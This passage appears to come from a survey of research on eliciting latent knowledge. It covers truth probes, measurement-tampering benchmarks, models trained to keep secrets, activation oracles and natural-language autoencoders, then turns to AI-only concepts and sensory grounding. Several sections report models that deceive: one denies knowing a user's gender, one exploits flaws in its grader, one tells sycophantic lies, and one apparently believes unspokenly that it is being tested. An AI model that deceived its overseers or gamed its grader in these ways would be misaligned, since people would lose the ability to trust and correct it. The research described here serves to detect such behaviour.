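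Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. The plan works only if explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He still believes that good explanations would help developers define training goals by the causes of what they observe, as in the glider example. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because finding the explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle.

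## Have experiments recovered what a model knows where human labels mislead?

While ARC was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, other researchers tried simpler methods on real language models. Most of them used a very simple reporter called a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal state) and outputs "yes" or "no". A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough.

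These experiments have often found the right answer in a model's activations when its output was wrong. It has been harder to ensure that a probe finds the answer itself rather than something correlated with it.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can mislead, one option is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", added "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other, and ran both copies through a model. They then trained a linear probe to give the two copies probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training minimized the average of

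[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertain outputs, since the probe could otherwise get zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe on that model was right 82.1% of the time without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them.

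Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions is just as consistent as the truth, so consistency alone cannot replace labels. For example, a probe could detect whether a question contains the letter z, giving p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question with a z and the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero. Which property the probe learns then depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

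Farquhar and colleagues asked a model whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "banana" from those ending in "shed". In a second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, described as an expert that everyone agrees with. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, the prompts only described Alice's general outlook, but almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on the topic where it differed from the truth.

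This is the human simulator's mistake in a real network. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts, so checking for consistency can't distinguish the two, and Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated checks to have the same problem. But the experiments made Alice's opinion unusually prominent. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

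### Models with two answers to every question

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used labels again, but only where people could trust them. They trained models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it mentioned Bob. In one of the 12 sets of questions, Bob accepts a sum as true if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. Training eight base models on each set produced 96 "quirky" models.

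The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

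On those training questions, the model was always about to output the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either the output or the correct answer. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as a probe on the best layer. They could identify this layer without knowing the right answers to Bob's questions.

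Consistency-based probes recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though the method's supposed advantage was that it could use unlabeled questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a crude version of ARC's plan to flag outputs with unusual causes. They recorded how probes on every layer respond to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from this pattern. For the best probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The method worked nearly perfectly where the model had learned to give Bob different answers and less well where it hadn't, so it was probably detecting more than Bob's name.

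The transfer from easy to hard questions is encouraging for anchoring, since a translator also has to extend from cases people can label to cases they can't. But because Alice is never wrong, a probe for "what Alice would say" would score exactly as well as a probe for the truth, so the experiment doesn't test for a human simulator. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, which the researchers added by briefly retraining models that could already answer many of the questions. The truth might be harder to isolate in a system that learned to mislead people over long training. Simply varying the wording more cut the average share of the gap recovered from 63% to 41% on one model.

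### Truth probes on unfamiliar data

Later studies trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on some early layers were nearly perfect on simple facts but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. One possible explanation is that these probes had learned to detect whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes on the middle layers worked on both simple facts and their negations.

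*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements worked on some kinds of lying but missed sycophantic lies, where the model tells people what they want to hear. This matters for the SmartVault because a sycophantic answer follows what a person believes. A probe trained on every kind of data at once worked well on all of them, so this model seems to have a general direction for truth. However, finding it took labeled examples of each kind of lie, and nobody can supply those for a deception that people don't recognize.

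The same study found that sycophantic lies were more like other lies in models without chat training than in models with it. Developers who rely on a probe may therefore need to recheck it after each stage of training.

Evidence is mixed on whether a change of style breaks probes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correct answers to medical questions mostly still worked when the register changed. Switching to questions from a different exam hurt their performance much more. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a larger model to chance. It also cites evidence that a new context rotates and rescales the direction for truth without destroying it. If so, correcting the probe resembles matching two networks that differ by a rotation, and a few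 reliable examples from the new context might be enough, though people lack such examples in the cases that matter most.

Deception that a model has learned for itself is another difficult case. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, researchers trained probes on models instructed to lie, then applied them to models that deceive without instructions. The probes worked on one such model and failed on another, whose reasoning and final answers diverged.

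### Several measurements of one outcome

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing redundancy itself. Its four datasets pair each text with several yes-or-no measurements of a single outcome. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no", which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. The task is to distinguish fake positives from real ones without true labels for the untrusted part. The score is again an AUROC, the chance that a real positive ranks above a fake one.

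The measurements all agree in both cases, so their agreement can't tell the cases apart. One technique instead uses examples where the measurements disagree. In the diamond dataset, 15% of the untrusted examples have mixed measurements, as you would expect if tampering worked on some measurements but not others. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these mixed examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement is positive. If the model represents successful tampering and partly failed tampering similarly, the probe should detect both.

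| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a simulated vault still holds a diamond | Three properties of the vault | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three features of an edited version | The disagreement probe beat simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
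| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten test cases | No technique came much closer to a probe trained on the truth |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the techniques did on the diamonds. They write in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that four did. They attribute the poor results on programs to the models, which were bad at predicting even the measurements.

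Redundant measurements therefore helped on some of the datasets because they sometimes disagreed. If the same tampering always falsifies every sensor's reading, there are no disagreements to learn from. The benchmark doesn't show how often an AI would tamper in that way, because its researchers set up the discrepancies themselves rather than training an AI to produce them.

### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

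A model can also answer correctly about everything except one particular fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's responses and from its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the test to three kinds of secret. One kind of model had a secret word, another followed a hidden instruction in an encoded part of the prompt, and a third gave advice suited to one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

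A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, was given a conversation and whatever a technique had extracted, and tried to guess the secret. Information from the activations usually helped. Information extracted the same way from the original model, before it had learned the secret, helped little or not at all, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the auditor more text.

But the most effective techniques didn't look inside the model. When the researchers wrote the first few words of a confession and let the model continue, the auditor identified the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. No technique worked well on the secret word when the researchers asked the model about it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. For anchoring, failing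 to find knowledge in one internal state therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

The result for the secret word also depended on how the researchers hid it. In an earlier draft, the training data contained no unrelated conversations, and the activations were biased toward the secret even when it wasn't relevant, which made the search unrealistically easy. The researchers trained the later models on at least ten unrelated examples for each one that taught the secret.

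### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in English. They trained these activation oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task: describing a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones that the activations came from.

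The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but they found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the hidden instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Techniques that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle might do well just by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from its text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly named facts such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. These low scores may be partly due to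 the models themselves. The open models answered more than 80% of ordinary questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists prompt reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

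In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model without using questions and answers. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

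This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training the models on ordinary summaries and then penalizing changes in style. Translating the texts into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies probably weren't relying on a hidden code. But the texts often contained false details. For instance, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that came up repeatedly.

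Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test because a text could be enough to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but needn't describe its contents. The measures of redundancy have this limitation too, since conditional entropy shows that one thing determines another but not what either means.

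The objection matters most where nobody can check the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. They examined 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any of these points mentioned a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. On ordinary coding work, the share was 4%. The share fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested.

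Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They point out that it could be a representation of how artificial the prompt looks, which would respond to all these changes in the same way as a belief that the model is being tested. The difference is like that between what a camera shows and what is in the room, and here there is no independent way to check which one the activations represent.

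### A test without an answer key

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers before they started. They wrote Bob's mistakes, chose the secret words and decided which measurements would be wrong. They had good reason to, because, as Mallen and colleagues note, there would be no correct answers to measure progress against in subjects where experts actually struggle.

However, knowing the answer can affect the choice of method even if nobody trains on it. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to feature in their paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a model whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. The auditor didn't know the motive but sometimes discovered it using the texts, without searching the training data. But the researchers had taken the activations from a layer where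 earlier work had located the relevant concept. Texts from a later layer didn't mention it.

In one case, however, the activations pointed to a fact that the researchers didn't know and could then verify. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language, and nobody knew why. The texts contained references to Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This is only one success, and the researchers already had the concept of a Russian speaker.

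A stricter test would use questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will settle, such as the results of experiments still in progress. Researchers would choose the probe, the layer and the wording in advance, then record the reporter's answers and the best forecasts of people who had seen the same evidence. Suppose those people get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A reporter that merely simulates them would also score 90%, but it would get the other 100 questions wrong, whereas a direct translator would get them right wherever the model did. Researchers would therefore report the score on those 100 questions.

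A low score could mean either that the reporter failed or that the model didn't know the answers. To find out which, researchers could wait until the results were in, train a new probe on some of the true answers, and test it on the rest. If the new probe did well and the original reporter didn't, the reporter would be at fault. Mallen and colleagues did something similar for Bob's questions and recovered 98% of the gap, which showed that the information was in the model.

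One team could train a model to have an unusual piece of knowledge, and a second team could investigate the model without being told what kind of thing to look for. This would also remove the advantage of knowing the concept. The second team would have to choose its own layers and methods too. Both tests would still cover only facts that somebody eventually learns and concepts that somebody already has.

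## What happens when only the AI perceives the structure?

An AI can pick up patterns that people miss in the same data. How a translator can help depends on what the person lacks. The person may have the concept but no evidence in this instance, like a doctor who has an X-ray but not the patient's records. The person may have the evidence but not know how to read it, in which case they could learn to or build an instrument that can. Or the person may have no concept that matches the pattern.

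Conditional entropy doesn't separate these cases well because, as with the scrambled message, it doesn't account for what people can compute. A network may be able to work out a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, while a doctor looking at the same photograph can only guess.

### Sex in the eye and race in the X-ray

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from one collection and 999 from another. The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups, although nobody had thought these photographs showed a patient's sex. The researchers made maps of the image regions that mattered most to each prediction, and eye doctors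 looked at 100 of these images without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they didn't show which features there the network used.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUROC of 0.93, though accuracy was only 78.6% on patients from a different source. Their network did worse on patients with disease of the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, so some of the signal is probably there. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUROC of 0.80 with a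 mixed group of clinic patients. The signal is real, but how well a network detects it depends on the patients and the images.

People can measure some of the cues. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women tend to have a more oval optic disc, higher green and blue intensities, and an artery that runs closer to the fovea. Combined, these measurements gave an AUROC of about 0.78 in young adults. The measurements don't seem to account for everything the networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the specific features as elusive.

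But doctors can learn to see at least part of the difference. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to identify new features and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts, even though they had been looking at the evidence throughout their careers. Afterward, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect.

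Race in medical images is a similar case. In *Reading Race* (2021), researchers trained networks to recognize patients' race from several kinds of image, including chest X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. They tested the networks on images from other hospitals, checked whether differences in disease or body build could explain the predictions, and then investigated how the networks recognized race. They wanted to explain a known disparity in how well medical AI performed for patients of different races.

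Sex and race are ordinary human concepts, and patients' records include labels for them. A researcher can therefore find the matching variable in a network without knowing which image features it depends on.

### Features that look like noise

Other features have no obvious human counterpart. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary image collections contain many "non-robust" features, which predict an image's label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

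Researchers can test this by changing the pixels in a photograph of a dog, too slightly for anyone to notice, until a network classifies it as a cat, and then labeling it "cat". They do the same for a whole collection of photographs, choosing each new label at random, and train a second network on the results. A person sees only photographs with random labels, but the second network learns enough from them to classify ordinary photographs well. Only the tiny changes connected the pictures to their labels, so those changes must contain information about real cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that when researchers removed non-robust features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

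Researchers disagree about how alien these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns entangled with features people recognize, and may be easier to interpret than they look. Others are artifacts of the dataset.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some of the pixel changes that fool a network exploit blind spots specific to its weights, rather than features of the data. These blind spots don't correspond to anything in the world, so there is nothing to translate. Before trying to interpret a strange variable, researchers could therefore check whether separately trained networks respond to the same pattern.

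### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In chess, people and machines work from the same board, so any difference between them must lie in their concepts or their calculations. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers can read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

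Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They represent a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives each position a score based on the activations in one layer. To find the weights, they take a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and a clearly worse line from the same position. They then look for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which

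v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. (There has to be some margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy this.)

For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. After one move, they are (2, 1, 0) in the better line and (1, 1, 2) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) score the better line higher both times, by 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the first number may represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases. If a plan works by preventing something, the researchers look for weights that score the better line lower.

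Researchers studying AlphaZero focused on positions where two versions of slightly different strength chose different moves, because those positions probably involve ideas learned late in training. They also chose layers where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from human games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

Most of the candidate concepts failed one of two tests. The first was whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in less than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others, using random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

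The second test was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive. Because the test only measures what happens in human games, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely use could count as new.

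Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and moved on to new puzzles about the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
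| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts.

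The study also had no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have differed in difficulty and the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but would be lost without the pawn move. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none, but described a similar idea as "not natural". Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero emphasizes the value of the pieces less than people do and switches more readily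 between sides of the board. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters' play changed in real games.

Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from them that nobody can yet put into words.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that only the AI has. A new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it and combine it with ordinary language. It also reminds them that a model's idea of a "good" answer may not be theirs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer the objection that existing words can describe anything by arguing that long descriptions are unwieldy, as if you had to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one.

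Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and adjust only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until prompts that contain the word produce the right kind of response. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The paper's example of an "extremely not" good answer is a refusal, which hints that Gemma tends to rate refusals as bad answers.

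In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal responses and the training examples. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%. The descriptions sometimes failed to capture what a word did, though. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap.

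The oddest synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. A description can therefore pass their test even if it means nothing to a person. You could test whether people understand a description by asking them to use it to predict what the model will do.

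People already had all seven concepts. A later experiment in the same paper came closer to a machine concept by using a word for responses that a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt. The word let the researchers control the concept, but it didn't explain the concept to them.

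New words may not be worth adding where English already has a phrase for the concept. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, while plain instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, plain instructions did better, by 85.7% to 69.2%. The model also produced made-up words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were confused attempts to produce the new word.

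### Creating an anchor that did not exist

If people have the concept but no evidence, they can collect more observations. A patient's record shows the patient's sex, and a scale under the diamond helps when someone may have tampered with the camera. But this verifies the AI's answer only when somebody makes the extra observation. In other cases, the AI may be relying on a cue that no longer works, and the drop from 0.97 to 0.80 for retinal photographs shows how much performance can change with the patients and images. People also need to know what to measure. Using the theorems on unshared variables, researchers can sometimes isolate a variable that only the AI's sensor registers, but they can't name it. They could then try many instruments and see which reading tracks it.

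Teaching is the better remedy when the evidence is available but people can't read it. It remains uncertain whether the student has learned the AI's concept or a similar one that gives the same answers on the test. An independent answer key helps a lot. The ophthalmologists could check their answers against patients' records, and chess players can play on and see who wins. The grandmasters' moves, however, counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. In a subject with no answer key besides the AI's answers, someone learning the AI's mistakes would appear to be making progress.

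If nobody can learn the concept, people can still describe it by its effects on variables that humans and the AI share. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict from the retina alone whether a patient would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator, although the test group had only 150 such events. A doctor could use this prediction without knowing what the network detects. However, two variables can have the same effects on everything measured so far and still differ in effects that are unmeasured or take longer to appear. The non-robust image features carry a similar risk, since they predict labels well until somebody makes a change too small to see.

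### When does an untranslated concept matter?

An untranslated concept matters to a decision if knowing its value could change what a person would choose. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, and the average risk is 5%. An AI has an unnamed variable that is high in one in five patients. If the risk is 7% for those patients and 4.5% for the others, the doctor shouldn't treat either group, so the variable doesn't affect the decision. If the risks are 21% and 1%, the doctor should treat the first group, but can do so knowing only each patient's risk, without a name for the variable.

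Knowing the predicted risk isn't enough if people care about the variable itself. If the variable turned out to track race, a hospital would want to know, even if the predictions were accurate on average. If it tracked which camera took the photograph, the predictions could fail when the hospital bought a new camera.

Decisions are hardest when the important effects are ones people didn't think to check. The mirror-image dog is an example, since each of its organs would look normal on inspection. If two plans have the same effects on every shared variable, but one pushes an unnamed variable far outside its usual range, it seems sensible to choose the other. This precaution doesn't require anyone to understand the variable, but it could rule out good plans too.

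## What happens when only the human perceives the structure?

A person may ask an AI about something for which the AI has no variable. The AI may never have received the relevant data, like someone who has read every cookbook but never tasted saffron. Or it may have plenty of data and predict it well, but have nothing in its model that matches the human concept. More data could solve the first problem but make the second worse, since a better model may have even less use for the concept.

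### Smells and movements in a model trained on text

Language models are useful for studying missing data because people learn much of what they know through their senses and movements. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng et al., 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. Some questions were about the senses, such as how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it, and others were about movement, such as how much a concept involves the hands or torso. The non-sensorimotor questions included how pleasant or exciting a word is.

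For each feature, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no shortfall.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 features) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

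When asked about sensations and movements, these 2023 models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word. The study therefore measured the models' knowledge of human experience, which a translator would also need.

How closely models match people depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings, whereas the models mostly gave associated words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. No model's correlation with people was above about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. But when the models rated words on named features, the best one reached 0.76,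 against a human ceiling of about 0.87.

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal states of two small models. For some sensory features, they found a variable that followed the human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did. An AI's poor answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a concept.

### Does training on images supply what is missing?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

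However, GPT-4 is also much larger than GPT-3.5, by one estimate ten times as large. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which is probably similar in size but can also process audio and video. GPT-4o's ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's were. This comparison can't settle whether images help, because both models can process them.

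A more informative comparison is between a text-only model and a version of the same model also trained on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The versions with image training scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. In two newer pairs that Chlapanis and colleagues tested, the text-only models gave the more human-like ratings, though the models in each pair may have differed in other ways too. Studies of brain activity have also had mixed results, according to *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026). So far, training on images hasn't reliably made models' concepts more human.

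Human ratings seem to work better. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. They then compared how the model and people arranged a separate set of words by similarity. Training had raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, even though the test words were English and the Dutch data covered no motor features. Since the model could extend the ratings to new words and another language, it had probably already learned much of the necessary information.

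The training helped least with taste, where the correlation with human ratings reached only 0.56. Wu and colleagues suggest that there was little variation to learn from because most words have almost no taste or smell. Training on the same kind of information as questions and answers also did little to improve the ratings. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty: nobody knows how much sensory information language already contains.

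### Knowledge that people don't write down

People also leave out much that they could put into words. They rarely write that a banana is yellow, and "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, 2021) found that the colors language models associated with objects matched the skewed colors in text more closely than the real ones. Training on images reduced the error.

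But image captions also leave things out. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of captions in a collection of two billion describe where things are in relation to each other, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". On average, the open models they tested scored 54 percentage points below people on questions about position, number, time and what is absent from a picture. More data of the same kind would help very little, because people go on leaving out the same things. Translating captions from other languages didn't help either. Asking the people who wrote the captions for the missing details did help.

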